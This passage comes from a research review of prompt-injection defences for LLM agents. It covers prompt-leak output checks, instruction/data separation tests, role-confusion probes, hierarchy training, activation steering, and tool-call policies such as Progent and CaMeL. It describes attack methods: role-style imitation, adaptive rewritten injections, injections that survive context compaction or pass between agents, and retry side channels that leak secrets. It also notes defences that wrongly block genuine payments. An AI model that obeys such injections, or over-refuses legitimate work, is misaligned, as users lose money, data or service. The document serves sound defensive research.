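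Short tests would have missed most of these failures. The worst leak from the chatbot with security rules at both ends scored 0.05 after 25 rounds but reached 0.95 in round 277. In most cases the attacker made little progress for a long time and then suddenly got everything.

The ninth configuration used every layer except the output check. In 5,000 attacks it leaked 23 times, with a highest score of 0.1, so it never revealed a whole secret. The combination did much better than any of its parts alone.

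In further tests, the two configurations with the output check had no leaks. Deep and colleagues report a total of 15,000 attacks, although the six runs of 5,000 they describe would add up to 30,000.

The output check is ordinary code that compares each response with the system prompt and blocks any response that contains part of it. It examines content, as a filter does, but is otherwise closer to a verifiable control signal, because the developer decides in advance which text must stay private and the code looks for an exact match without interpreting anything. An attacker who persuades the model to reveal a password still can't change which password the code looks for. The check also has far less to cover than an input filter, because there are only a few secrets to match and endless ways to ask for them.

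An exact match is easy to avoid, however. The check would miss a secret that the model encoded, spelled out with spaces between the letters or described in other words. The scoring had the same weakness, because it also searched for exact text from the system prompt. The check was designed to block any response that the scoring would have counted as a leak, so the perfect result was almost guaranteed and doesn't show that no information escaped.

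Deep and colleagues observed in their tests that an attacker can also learn about a secret from how a chatbot refuses different questions. They recommend output checks above all, but also advise developers to keep secrets out of prompts wherever possible, since a model can't reveal a password it never receives.

The check would not help with the fraudulent invoice, because the attacker's account number isn't a secret that the company could list in advance.

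## Whether models obey the marks that separate instructions from data

A correct and unforgeable label on the supplier's email protects the company only if it changes what the model does with the hidden sentence.

### Moving an instruction from one place to another

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, proposed a way to measure this. They treat a model g as a function with two inputs, an instruction and some data. Given a task s, data d and an unrelated extra instruction x, the model's separation score is

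sep(g) = average of D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) )

Here D measures how much two sets of output probabilities differ. The first set comes from putting the extra instruction in the data, where the model should not carry it out, and the second from making it part of the instruction, where the model should carry it out. A model that joined its two inputs would give the same answers in both cases and score zero.

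Calculating D would require listing every possible answer, which is impossible, so the test uses extra instructions with one unmistakable answer. In one example, the task is to judge the sentiment of a paragraph about a product launch, and the extra instruction asks what a group of crows is called. The word "murder" is very unlikely to appear in the output unless the model answered that question. The practical score considers only the cases where the model follows the extra instruction when it appears among the instructions. The score is the share of those cases in which the model doesn't follow it when it appears in the data. If a model answers the crow question 800 times when it appears among the instructions, and in 600 of those cases also answers it when it appears in the data, its score is 200/800, or 25%.

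Zverev and colleagues ran the test on nine models from 2024 or earlier, using 9,160 examples. The table shows six of the models. The last two columns give the share of extra instructions that each model followed when it was supposed to.

| Model | Separation, no measures | With best prompt | After fine-tuning | Followed when it should, no measures | Followed when it should, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
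| GPT-4 | 20.8% | 95.3% | not tested | 83.3% | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.6% | 89.5% | not tested | 79.2% | not tested |
| Llama 3 8B | 30.8% | 49.8% | 98.4% | 86.0% | 51.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 44.3% | 62.6% | 93.3% | 83.3% | 16.5% |
| Phi-3 mini | 13.3% | 30.8% | 97.0% | 84.8% | 69.2% |
| Gemma 2B | 73.2% | 92.4% | 95.0% | 36.7% | 30.1% |

More capable models were not better at separating instructions from data. Gemma 2B had the highest separation score without any defences, but it followed barely a third of the extra instructions when it should have. The researchers suspect that weak models struggle to do two tasks at once, while strong ones do both. Fine-tuning produced high separation scores but made most models much worse at following instructions.

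The prompt that worked best for GPT-4 put the task and the data in labelled blocks and told the model to obey only the task block. It worked well, although GPT-4 may have had an advantage because it had helped to write the test. The model still followed about 400 extra instructions that it should have treated as data, and none of these came from an attacker trying to get past the labels.

### What later models score

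Zverev and colleagues ran the same test on models up to Qwen 3 8B. They report that ASIDE, which rotates the embeddings of data tokens, raised separation scores by 12 to 44 percentage points over the same models with boundary tokens, and changed usefulness little for most models. ISE again gave no consistent improvement.

In *SecOPD*, Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) turned the 9,160 examples into attacks on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model released this year. They wrote each injection in six fixed ways and counted the attacker as successful if any of the six worked. Without a defence, the attacker succeeded in 99.4% of cases. This test is harsher than the original, so the figure can't be converted into a separation score, but it shows that a recent model may still follow almost any simple instruction it finds in its data.

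Other recent models resist far more injections. In Anthropic's tests, some Claude models obeyed well under 1% of injections when the attacker had a single attempt. Training against injections probably explains much of the difference, which raises the question of what that training teaches.

### Measuring which role a model perceives

A model that obeys an email might have mistaken the email's text for the user's, or it might have identified the source correctly and obeyed anyway. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) argues for the first explanation. Chat software puts tags around each piece of text in a prompt to mark its role, such as user or tool. The paper claims that models often infer the role from how the text sounds and give the tag much less weight.

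To test this, the researchers built "role probes", which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations. They trained the probes on passages of neutral web text, with a copy of each passage placed inside the tags for each of five roles: system, user, tool, the model's reasoning and the model's answers. The wording was the same in all five copies, so a probe could learn only how the tags changed the activations. Ordinary conversations would not have worked as training data, because text in user tags normally also sounds like a user, and a probe could have learned to recognise the style instead of the tags.

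For each token t, the probe gives the probability of each role. "Userness", for example, is

Userness(t) = P(user | hₜ)

where hₜ is the token's activations, usually from a middle layer of the model.

The researchers first tried the probes on a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. With the correct tags in place, the model's reasoning scored 85% on average for the reasoning role. Without any tags, it scored 83%. When the researchers put the whole conversation inside user tags, the reasoning still scored 85% for the reasoning role and only 2% for the user role. The probes had learned only from tags, yet they responded to style, which suggests that the model represents tags and style in much the same way.

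Ye and colleagues then took 200 real conversations and moved the users' messages into tool tags, where an agent would find an injected command. If tags determined the role, Userness would fall to about zero and "Toolness" would rise to about 100%.

| Model | Userness in user tags | Userness in tool tags | Toolness in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
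| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Changing the tag lowered Userness by only 3 to 12 percentage points. The researchers write that "sounding like a role is indistinguishable from being one".

The probes also showed that the later a token came in the text, the less it registered as part of the system prompt. Inserting more system tags made no difference. This may explain why earlier work found that system prompts lose priority as they get longer.

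### Role confusion and attack success

The researchers next attacked six OpenAI models with text that imitated the style of a trusted role. The models complied with 313 harmful requests at most 4% of the time when the requests were plain or used standard jailbreaks. Adding the imitation raised the average rate to about 60%. Removing the imitation's style but keeping its argument lowered the rate to 10%. In gpt-oss-20b, the imitation scored 79% on average for the role it copied, compared with 68% for genuine text in that role.

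These attacks came mostly through the user's own message. To study indirect injection, Ye and colleagues had an agent running gpt-oss-20b summarise web pages that contained a command to upload a private file. They placed the same command in 212 different surroundings, which imitated a trusted role to different degrees. They measured the Userness of the command alone and grouped 1,000 attempts by that measurement. The success rate rose almost steadily from 2% in the group with the lowest Userness to 70% in the group with the highest.

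The command never changed, so its wording can't explain the difference. Userness also predicted success when the surrounding texts all claimed the same role, so the effect doesn't depend only on the claimed role. The model may therefore represent the sentence in the supplier's email as something the employee wrote, even if the sentence is correctly tagged.

### Perceiving a role or memorising attacks

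Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways a model could resist the hidden sentence. One is role perception, where the model identifies the sentence as part of an email and so doesn't follow it. The other is attack memorisation, where the model recognises the sentence as an attack because it resembles attacks in the model's training data.

Role perception and memorisation would both give a good score on a benchmark of familiar attacks. Only role perception should protect against new ones, because it depends on where a sentence came from, which the attacker can't change by rewording. Memorisation fails once a sentence no longer resembles anything the model has learned to distrust. It can also block legitimate work, because a model that has learned to distrust any change of bank details may refuse when the employee asks for one.

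Ye and colleagues conclude that current models rely on memorisation. Their evidence is that tags barely affect the probes and that adaptive attackers regularly beat models with excellent benchmark scores. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, a post about the paper, Willison (2026) goes further and takes the paper to confirm that models cannot tell their own privileged text from untrusted input.

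The results don't go that far, because the probes covered four open models, the largest with about 120 billion parameters, and the tests that linked Userness to successful attacks used only gpt-oss-20b. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) repeated the measurement on that model and on a version of Qwen3-30B. In gpt-oss-20b, successful attacks again had higher Userness than failed ones at all 12 layers examined. But the injected text usually scored higher as tool output than the genuine record beside it did, so the model had not simply mistaken it for a user's message. In Qwen3-30B, Userness did not predict success.

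A model can also correctly work out which instruction has priority and then break it. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) describes a test in which the system prompt contained a secret code and forbade the model to reveal it. A user asked the model to describe the system prompt as pseudocode. The model noted in its reasoning that the secret code must not appear but then included it in the answer, so better role perception would not have prevented this mistake.

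### Training models to follow the hierarchy

The main reply to Ye and colleagues is that training could make models give more weight to the tag. Their own results partly support this. Imitating a trusted role's style worked more than 80% of the time on the gpt-oss models and o4-mini, but 17% to 52% on the GPT-5 models, which have additional safety training. Ye and colleagues expect further training to make models better at spotting this kind of imitation, but they consider that more memorisation.

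OpenAI's researchers tried to avoid teaching such shortcuts. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, start from a precise version of the instruction hierarchy, with a level for the developer between the system prompt and the user. Let Cᵢ be the set of responses that would satisfy the instructions of role i. Going down the ranking, the set of acceptable responses B changes as follows:

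Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any response satisfies both, otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

The model therefore ignores a lower role's instruction only when it conflicts with a higher role's. This would not stop the invoice fraud, because an email's instruction to use a particular account does not conflict with the employee's request. The developer would have to add a rule against taking instructions from emails.

Each training task has a simple high-ranking instruction, such as keeping a PIN secret, and ordinary code that can check whether a response obeys it. A second model writes a conflicting message and revises it based on whether it worked, so the attacks get harder as the trained model improves. A model could do well by refusing everything that mentions a PIN, so in some tasks the PIN is not confidential and a refusal counts as a failure.

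After this training, GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests of robustness rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. It resisted 88.2% of attacks by people who adapted their attempts, up from 63.8%. It also improved on several kinds of task and attack that were not in the training data, which memorising wordings would not explain. However, its win rate against an older OpenAI model on ordinary chat requests fell from 71% to 66%. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) likewise finds that training on more varied conflicts helps.

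### Training on answers to the clean email

Peng and colleagues identify another weakness in earlier training. Methods such as SecAlign judge a whole answer at once, but a model often does the user's task and then the attacker's in the same answer. Their method, SecOPD, scores each token separately.

The model in training receives a document with an injection and writes an answer. A frozen copy of the original model receives the same document without the injection, and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of that answer. The score for token t is

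Aₜ = log P_original(token | clean document) − log P_trained(token | document with injection)

Both probabilities also depend on the tokens already in the answer. Suppose a word belongs to the summary the user wanted, and the original model gives it a probability of 40% while the model in training gives it 20%. The score is log 2, or about 0.7, so training makes the word more likely. For a word that belongs to a reply to the attacker, the probabilities might be 0.1% and 50%. The score is then about −6.2, so training makes the word much less likely. The injection can't hijack the original model during this step because that model never receives it.

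The table compares versions of Qwen3.6-27B. The adaptive attack used a separate attacking model for each version, trained against that version and given ten tries per case. The reinforcement learning version received one score for each whole answer. The last column is the average score on seven tests of ordinary ability.

| Version | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attack | AgentDojo, fixed attack | Ordinary ability |
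|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99.4% | 97.9% | 26.7% | 88.1% |
| Meta SecAlign | 28.9% | 94.0% | 5.5% | 88.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 15.0% | 61.2% | 0.7% | 83.1% |
| SecOPD | 1.3% | 9.0% | 4.7% | 88.1% |

This is the best evidence so far that training can make a model obey a mark. Most of the training examples contained plainly worded injections at the beginning or end of a document, yet the model also resisted most of the injections from an attacker trained to beat it. It lost almost none of its ability on ordinary tasks, whereas the fine-tuned models in the 2024 study lost more.

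The adaptive attack used short text tasks, however. On AgentDojo, where the agent uses tools, SecOPD faced only a fixed attack and did little better than Meta SecAlign. Peng and colleagues warn that stronger attacks may break their model and do not claim to have solved prompt injection. The method also assumes that the application already separates trusted text from untrusted text.

### Changing the activations directly

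CounterSteer leaves the model's weights alone and changes its activations while it runs, a technique known as activation steering. Russinovich, who works at Microsoft, compared activations from cases in which a model followed an injection with activations from cases in which it resisted. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, d, that should correspond to treating text as an instruction. When the agent reads a tool result, the software moves each token's activations h the opposite way at a few layers of the model:

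h′ = ‖h‖ × (h − ασd) / ‖h − ασd‖

Here σ is the typical spread of activations along the direction, and α sets the strength of the change. The rest of the formula restores the activations to their original length. The software applies this change to every token in every tool result, so there is no detector for an attacker to evade. The model also doesn't need to recognise a tag, because the software already tracks which tokens came from a tool.

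A direction in a model's activations that identifies attacks may still be useless for preventing them. Russinovich found one that separated attacks from other text cleanly, but steering along it left the attack success rate at about 30%. Steering along the direction for the user role reduced attack success on gpt-oss-20b but not on Qwen3-30B. CounterSteer therefore tests each direction by moving the activations both ways along it, to check that attacks become less successful one way and more successful the other. Similarly, a signal that a role probe can read may have little effect on what the model does.

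On 180 AgentDojo cases, CounterSteer cut attack success rates across five open models from 10–49% to 0.6–7.9%. The models still completed 93–100% as many ordinary tasks as before. The success rate of an adaptive attacker that revised its injections up to six times fell from 67.3% to 17.5% against gpt-oss-20b and from 73.0% to 18.8% against Qwen3-30B.

The method worked much less well on attacks like the one in the invoice example, where the user wants the tool call and the attacker changes a value in it. Russinovich tried 24 wordings on each of 18 such cases, and at least one wording succeeded in 13 of them, compared with all 18 without the defence. When the attacker wanted a different tool call, the attack succeeded in only 3 of 18 cases.

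The activations suggest why. For attacks that change a value, probes on the injected text and the rest of the prompt predicted whether the attack would succeed no better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.5. When the model was writing the changed value, the AUC was between 0.82 and 0.90. The model seemed to copy the attacker's sentence into its reasoning first and then take the value from that copy, which editing the tool result would not change. A version of gpt-oss-20b fine-tuned with SecAlign failed in only one of the 18 cases, but its training included the same families of wording, so memorisation could account for some of that result.

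CounterSteer has other drawbacks. Customers of closed models can't use it, and each open model needs its own direction. It leaves text that a user pastes into a request unchanged. Steering can also make it harder for a model to reason about what it reads. When Russinovich put multiple-choice questions inside a tool result, steering lowered gpt-oss-20b's accuracy by about 11 percentage points.

### Evidence that would show role perception

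A model that had memorised many attacks could also achieve a low attack success rate, so a low rate would not be enough to show that a model obeys the marks. A better test would keep the wording the same and change only the source. The model should pay a new account when the employee's request says to, and refuse when the same sentence arrives in an email. A model that relies on memorised attacks would tend to treat the two alike, either refusing the employee or obeying the email.

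The result should also hold for attack styles invented after the model was trained, and against attackers who keep revising. Some attacks might still succeed, but the success rate should no longer depend on how closely the text imitates a trusted role. A rate that rises from 2% to 70% with closer imitation, as it does for gpt-oss-20b, would become roughly flat.

Role probes could add evidence from inside the model. Ye and colleagues propose using them to check whether a defence changes how a model represents roles or only teaches it more patterns. If the defence changes how the model represents roles, the probes should identify user-style text in tool tags as tool output. This evidence would need to be paired with a causal test like Russinovich's, in which changing the role signal changes whether the model obeys. SecOPD is an obvious candidate for these tests, because its published results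 cover the model's behaviour but do not show whether it recognises the source of an injection or has learned to ignore a broad class of stray requests.

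## What checks outside the model fail to stop

A rule in ordinary code gives the same answer however persuasive the supplier's email is, which is why advocates of out-of-band control describe it as a guarantee. The guarantee holds only if the policy and any labels on the data are right, and it covers only harms that require a call the policy forbids.

### Progent and CaMeL against attackers who adapt

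In June, Narisetty and colleagues ran an adaptive test of Progent, which checks each tool call against a list of rules. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, ran the agent and also wrote Progent's rules. They took the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo environments, paired each one with every attacker goal in that environment, and ran the test three times.

The adaptive attack was a single handwritten template aimed at the model that updates Progent's policy. It described the attacker's action as a routine step the user had already authorised, to try to get the model to add it to the permitted actions. The table shows average attack success rates.

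| Environment | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent withstood attack, but it reduced the share of user tasks that the agent completed under the standard attack from 45.2% to 27.1%. Each task also needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model.

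A weak attack could produce the same result. An injection succeeds only if the agent proposes the attacker's tool call and Progent allows it. A success rate of 2.6% could mean that the agent proposed the call 26% of the time and Progent blocked nine in ten of those calls, or that the agent proposed it 2.6% of the time and Progent blocked none. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the gentler wording, chosen to get past the policy model, also made the agent less likely to obey. They didn't try the adaptive attack on an agent without Progent, which would have measured that effect. In the Workspace environment, the agent ignored every injection even with no defence, so those cases don't test Progent.

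The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which makes agent security tools based on this kind of check, so they have a commercial interest in the result. They call it preliminary and say that a stronger attack might succeed. Progent's developers earlier reported success rates of about 0.5% to 4.2% for adaptive attacks they wrote themselves.

A broader test in *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) supports the finding. Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote each injection six times, using only a count of how often each version had worked. The test covered 389 AgentDojo cases with five models.

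| Agent's model | Attack success: no defence | Progent | CaMeL | Tasks completed without attack: no defence | Progent | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 52.4% | 7.7% | 0% | 66.7% | 63.2% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 8.7% | 1.5% | 1.8% | 77.2% | 73.7% | 52.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.7% | 3.6% | 0.3% | 63.2% | 57.9% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16.5% | 4.6% | 0.5% | 89.5% | 78.9% | 38.6% |
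| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 70.2% | 63.2% | 40.4% |

With GPT-4o mini, the same attacker raised its success rate against the filter PIGuard from zero to 28%, so rewording helped much more against PIGuard than against either of these systems. But CaMeL more than halved the number of completed tasks with three of the five models. Progent did well on AgentDojo partly because few user requests in that benchmark tell the agent to follow a document's instructions. For many such requests, Progent's policy allowed the agent only to read. AgentDyn has more of these requests, and there Progent cut the share of completed tasks from 46.7% to 6.7% with GPT-4o mini and from 36.7% to 1.7% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

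However, this attacker didn't know which defence it faced, and to save money Ma and colleagues developed the attacks on Progent with a different policy-writing model from the one in the final test. They therefore treat their attack success rates as lower bounds on what a better-informed attacker could achieve.

Neither test included FIDES. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark published in October, tested Progent and a simplified version of CaMeL on command-line agents. Neither defence measurably improved security, although *INFUSE* limits that conclusion to its own adaptations of them.

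### Labels that are wrong from the start

If the employee copies the attacker's email into the request and asks the assistant to deal with it, CaMeL's planner will read the hidden sentence. A rule that accepts account numbers from the user will then accept the attacker's. The code works correctly, but the attacker's number was wrongly labelled as the user's before it ran.

Software can make this mistake even if the user does nothing to cause it. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) examines smolagents, an open-source framework for building agents. By default, version 1.26.0 gives tool results the user's role and merges them with neighbouring user messages. When the researchers added Progent, its policy named the attacker's account in all 16 banking cases, and the agent completed the attacker's action in 11 of them.

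Narisetty and colleagues argue that every system they surveyed under-specifies how to decide which text to trust. Someone has to decide which email header to trust, which part of a message an outsider wrote, and how to label text from another agent. Developers can reduce the risk by treating anything without a confirmed source as untrusted and by requiring tools to sign their output. A trusted tool may still return someone else's words, so Fei and colleagues would assign trust to each field separately. For example, an email server could be a trusted source for the time an email arrived, but not for an account number in the email.

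None of this identifies pasted text, which Fei and colleagues count as the user's own. A rule that allows payments only to accounts in the supplier register would still work despite the employee's mistake, provided the attacker can't also change the register.

### Policies written by a language model

When a language model writes the policy, a fixed check enforces any errors in that policy. Fei and colleagues found an example in Progent's policy updates. A user gave the agent the landlord's account number and asked what a notice from the landlord said. An attacker had written the notice, which gave a different account number as a plain fact. In 8 of 80 sessions, the policy model then updated the policy to allow a payment to the attacker's account.

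The researchers had Progent apply updates without confirmation, as its own scripts do. Its stricter setting would have required a person's approval before adding the permission. But approval also has risks, because an answer to one request may affect later ones. *When Answering Is Administering* (2026) examines this problem in ten systems, including Progent. It counts a failure whenever an answer lets the agent do something the operator's original rules forbade, in that session, a later one or another project.

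A model can also write rules that are too strict. Self-Evolving Defense (SED) analyses harmful actions by an agent and writes new policies to prevent them. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) shows that one successful injection can lead SED to write a rule that also blocks legitimate requests. For example, after one fraudulent invoice, a company's assistant might refuse a whole class of genuine payments. The attacker never edits the stored policies directly. SED still blocks the original attack, so a test that measured only attack success would miss the damage.

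In *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, Microsoft researchers Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026) propose deriving the rules from documents that outsiders can't write. They build a profile of each agent from the organisation's policies, the agent's role and the developer's configuration, in that order of priority if they conflict. The profile lists the agent's permitted tasks, tools and data, and what it must refuse. The user's request can't change it.

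The profile helped detectors judge whether an agent had stayed within its purpose. On more than 10,000 completed AgentDojo runs, a detector given the profile had an AUC of 0.949, compared with 0.897 for one given the agent's raw configuration. This is evidence that the profile captures something useful, but the test doesn't show that it could serve as a set of fixed rules, because the detector makes a judgement. Copty and colleagues also warn that the source documents may be incomplete or inconsistent, and that the profile may misrepresent them. But a profile stays in use for longer than a policy written for a single request, so it could be practical for a company to have someone check it.

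### Permissions lost when a conversation is compressed

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a long task approaches this limit, the agent's software has a model summarise the earlier conversation, and the agent continues from the summary. Developers call this compaction. Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in two programming agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In every case, the software inserted the summary as a message from the user.

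Progent reads the user's request from the latest user message. In one example, a user asks a banking agent about spending in March, and one of the transactions contains an injected instruction to pay the attacker. Progent blocks the payment because the question doesn't call for one. The agent's software then compresses the conversation, and the summary lists the blocked payment as unfinished work. When Progent derives a new policy from that summary, the only transfer it permits is the one to the attacker.

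The researchers had changed Progent to write a new policy for every request. The standard version writes the first policy once per session, so a summary would not be able to replace that policy. But an agent with a policy fixed at the first request completed the user's second task in only 7 of 60 sessions, compared with 41 of 60 when each request had its own policy.

After compaction, injections that Progent had blocked succeeded in 31 of 100 cases, almost as many as the 33 without any defence. The outcome depended on the summary's position. When the researchers put it in the user's message, the policy named the attacker's account in 16 of 30 cases, but when they supplied it as a tool result, the policy didn't change in any of 28.

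Better summarising models solve only part of the problem. Two newer OpenAI models kept the attacker's account or address in 220 summaries of injected instructions and marked it as suspicious in 219 of them, but they rarely marked false information that contained no instruction. The researchers repeated the landlord example with a compaction between the notice and a request to pay the rent. When GPT-4o wrote the policy from the summary, 91% of policies allowed a payment to the attacker's account, compared with 59% when GPT-5.5 wrote it. Policies written from the user's own messages never allowed the payment.

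A theorem in the paper explains why no better summary can fully solve this. Let p_L be the chance that a system permits an account number from a legitimate record, and p_A the chance that it permits one from a forged record. If the system receives only text, with no independent evidence of who wrote it, then

p_L − p_A ≤ TV

The total variation distance (TV) measures, from 0 to 1, how well anyone could distinguish legitimate records from forged ones by reading them. If TV is 0.1 and the system accepts 80% of legitimate records, it must accept at least 70% of forged ones. If the forgeries are perfect, TV is 0 and the system accepts both kinds equally often.

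Fei and colleagues therefore give the agent the summary and the policy writer the user's original messages. The software attaches a keyed hash to each message when it arrives. After compaction, code checks that the list of messages is complete, unaltered and in the right order. Completeness matters because a missing message might be the one in which the user cancelled a payment. If a check fails, the agent cannot call any tools.

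In 40 attacked sessions, seven attacks succeeded when Progent used the summary and none did when it used the verified messages. With the verified messages, the agent also completed 13 of the user's tasks instead of 9. It completed 19 when the software supplied the summary as a tool result, and 27 without compaction. The researchers tested this fix on replayed sessions and have not yet built it into a commercial agent. It also can't protect a user who asks the agent to pay whatever account the notice gives.

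OpenAI made a simpler change in October, when Codex's automatic reviewer began attributing summaries to the assistant. When the researchers rewrote a saved summary to include a fake user request, the older reviewer approved the attacker's call in 5 of 33 cases and the newer one in none. The researchers' own version of this filter still accepted an old user message as genuine after it was copied into a file that the agent could edit. The keyed hashes prevented this.

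CaMeL was less exposed because it attaches permissions to individual values. The attacker's action still succeeded in 3 of 36 banking cases after compaction, but in none when the researchers removed the injection from the summary.

### Agents that give instructions to other agents

A label can also disappear when one agent passes text to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL but with no policies on tool calls. A user asked the system to send Julie a Slack message summarising job applicants. A coordinating agent asked a database agent for the information, summarised the answer and asked a notification agent to send it.

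The attacker had put an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address. Neither the database agent's planner nor the coordinator's planner read it. But the coordinator's program inserted the summary, which contained the instruction, into its message to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole message as a request from its user, so its planner read the instruction and added the email to its plan.

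Tool-call policies would not necessarily prevent this attack. A rule that email addresses must come from the user would let the attacker's address through, because the notification agent has no record that the address came from a database. Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that in any system where agents can use tool results in the instructions they give each other, and at least one tool returns untrusted data, some user request will let that data change an agent's plan.

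Their fix, multi-CaMeL, separates each message into instructions and data:

```
notification_agent(
    message="Send the supplied summary to Julie on Slack.",
    variables={"summary": applicant_summary})
```

The notification agent's planner reads only the message and the variable's name. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool result. The variable keeps its labels when it moves between agents, so policies can still use the labels.

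The researchers divided the tools in AgentDojo's environments among groups of agents and ran 949 attack cases with each of five models. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and zero with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past the separate CaMeL agents did so by crossing from one agent to another. AgentDojo's attacks are fixed and weren't designed to cross between agents, so 0.2% probably understates the danger.

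Most of the drop in completed tasks comes from CaMeL itself. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the average share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points.

Multi-CaMeL requires a strict hierarchy in which each agent takes instructions from only one other. It doesn't yet cover agents that communicate as equals or share a memory or message queue. Untrusted data can still determine which planned branch an agent takes. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) describes a defence called COBRA that restricts those choices and checks the resulting web requests and tool calls. COBRA can't check effects that aren't visible in a request, and it needs approved descriptions of the services the agent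 uses.

### Side channels

An agent's choice of branch can reveal private information even if no private data leaves the system. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* gives an example in which a plan sends an outsider 1 in one branch and 0 in the other. Both numbers are part of the plan, so neither is labelled private. An injection makes the quarantined model's answer depend on the user's private notes, and the plan then uses that answer to choose the branch. The outsider learns something about the notes by seeing which number arrives.

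Checks outside the model can fail to stop side channels, which let an attacker learn a secret from how a system behaves. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two against their own system and discussed a third. *PolicySniff* (2026) summarises them. In the first, an agent may contact an outside service only when a private value meets some condition. In the second, a private value may cause an error that prevents a later visible action. The third depends on timing and requires access to a clock.

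CaMeL's strict mode responds to the first two. It adds a condition's labels to whatever happens as a result, so the numbers 1 and 0 would inherit the notes' private label. The timing attack fails because CaMeL's interpreter doesn't give programs access to a clock. But strict mode can only cover what the interpreter tracks, and Garby and colleagues found a leak in the ordinary Python code around the interpreter.

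When a policy stops a CaMeL program, the outer code starts another attempt. Whether the policy stops the program can depend on a secret, so each attempt may reveal one yes-or-no answer about it. Many security proofs allow a leak that small, but repeated attempts reveal much more, because k answers can distinguish 2ᵏ possibilities. An attacker who could arrange 20 suitable attempts could learn a bank balance of up to a million pounds to the nearest pound, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576.

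Limiting or removing retries would reduce this leak, and multi-CaMeL doesn't retry failed programs. Garby and colleagues' language, LLMbda, lets developers write the retry loop inside the program, where the labels cover it.

These leaks matter more for an assistant that holds secrets than for one that only pays invoices, since learning a balance doesn't move money. Checks on tool calls can't stop some of them. *PolicySniff* describes an observer who shares a graphics processor with the agent's model. The observer can infer which policy the model has in memory by measuring their own computations while the model runs, without injecting text or waiting for the agent to use a tool.

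## Which tasks still need filters

Separation leaves a filter little to do when a planner can write every step before any model reads the email. Whether it can depends on the request. Ma and colleagues sort requests by how much they leave to outside text:

- A fully specified request gives the action and every detail, such as a change of address with the new address written out.
- A parameter-open request gives the action but leaves some details to a document, such as paying the bill in a particular file.
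- An action-open request leaves even the action to a document, such as doing everything on a to-do list.

Paying an invoice is parameter-open because the agent can follow a fixed plan and take only values from the email, which rules can limit. An action-open request, such as doing the items on a to-do list, has no fixed plan because the outside text determines the actions. A rule that outside text may never choose an action would block items added by an attacker, but it would also block the genuine ones.

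Someone or something then has to judge the content, and filters are least reliable on these action-open requests. When Ma and colleagues attacked an agent running GPT-4o mini behind the filter PIGuard, their revised injections succeeded in 17.3% of fully specified cases and 54.2% of action-open ones. The filters ProtectAI and DataFilter also let through roughly half of the attacks on action-open tasks. When the user has asked the agent to follow a list, an attacker can write the injection as one more item that doesn't look like an attempt to take over the agent.

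Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, which all restrict the agent's actions, kept attack success at or below 11% for every kind of request. DRIFT plans the permitted tool calls in advance and has a model judge later departures from the plan. ROPE, by some of the same researchers, accepts a sensitive value only if it traces back to the user. But for many action-open requests, Progent and DRIFT permitted only tools that read data, which also prevented the agent from doing what the user wanted.

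### A direct comparison on 40 cases

Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, tested both kinds of defence on attacks that separation handles badly. For each of the 40 user tasks in AgentDojo's office environment, they picked one of the benchmark's attacks at random. A language model then rewrote each attack so that it took effect only under a stated condition, concerned the same subject as the user's task, and changed the content of a tool call or answer without changing which tools the agent used.

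The agent used GPT-5.6-Luna, except in the test of Meta SecAlign, which is itself a model. None of the 40 original attacks worked against any configuration, even with no defence, but some of the rewritten attacks did.

| Defence | Successful attacks out of 40 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 17.5% |
| CaMeL | 1 | 2.5% |
| PromptArmor | 3 | 7.5% |
| DeBERTa classifier | 3 | 7.5% |
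| MELON | 8 | 20% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 7 | 17.5% |

Under attack, the agent completed 90% of the users' tasks with PromptArmor, 40% with the classifier and 27.5% with CaMeL.

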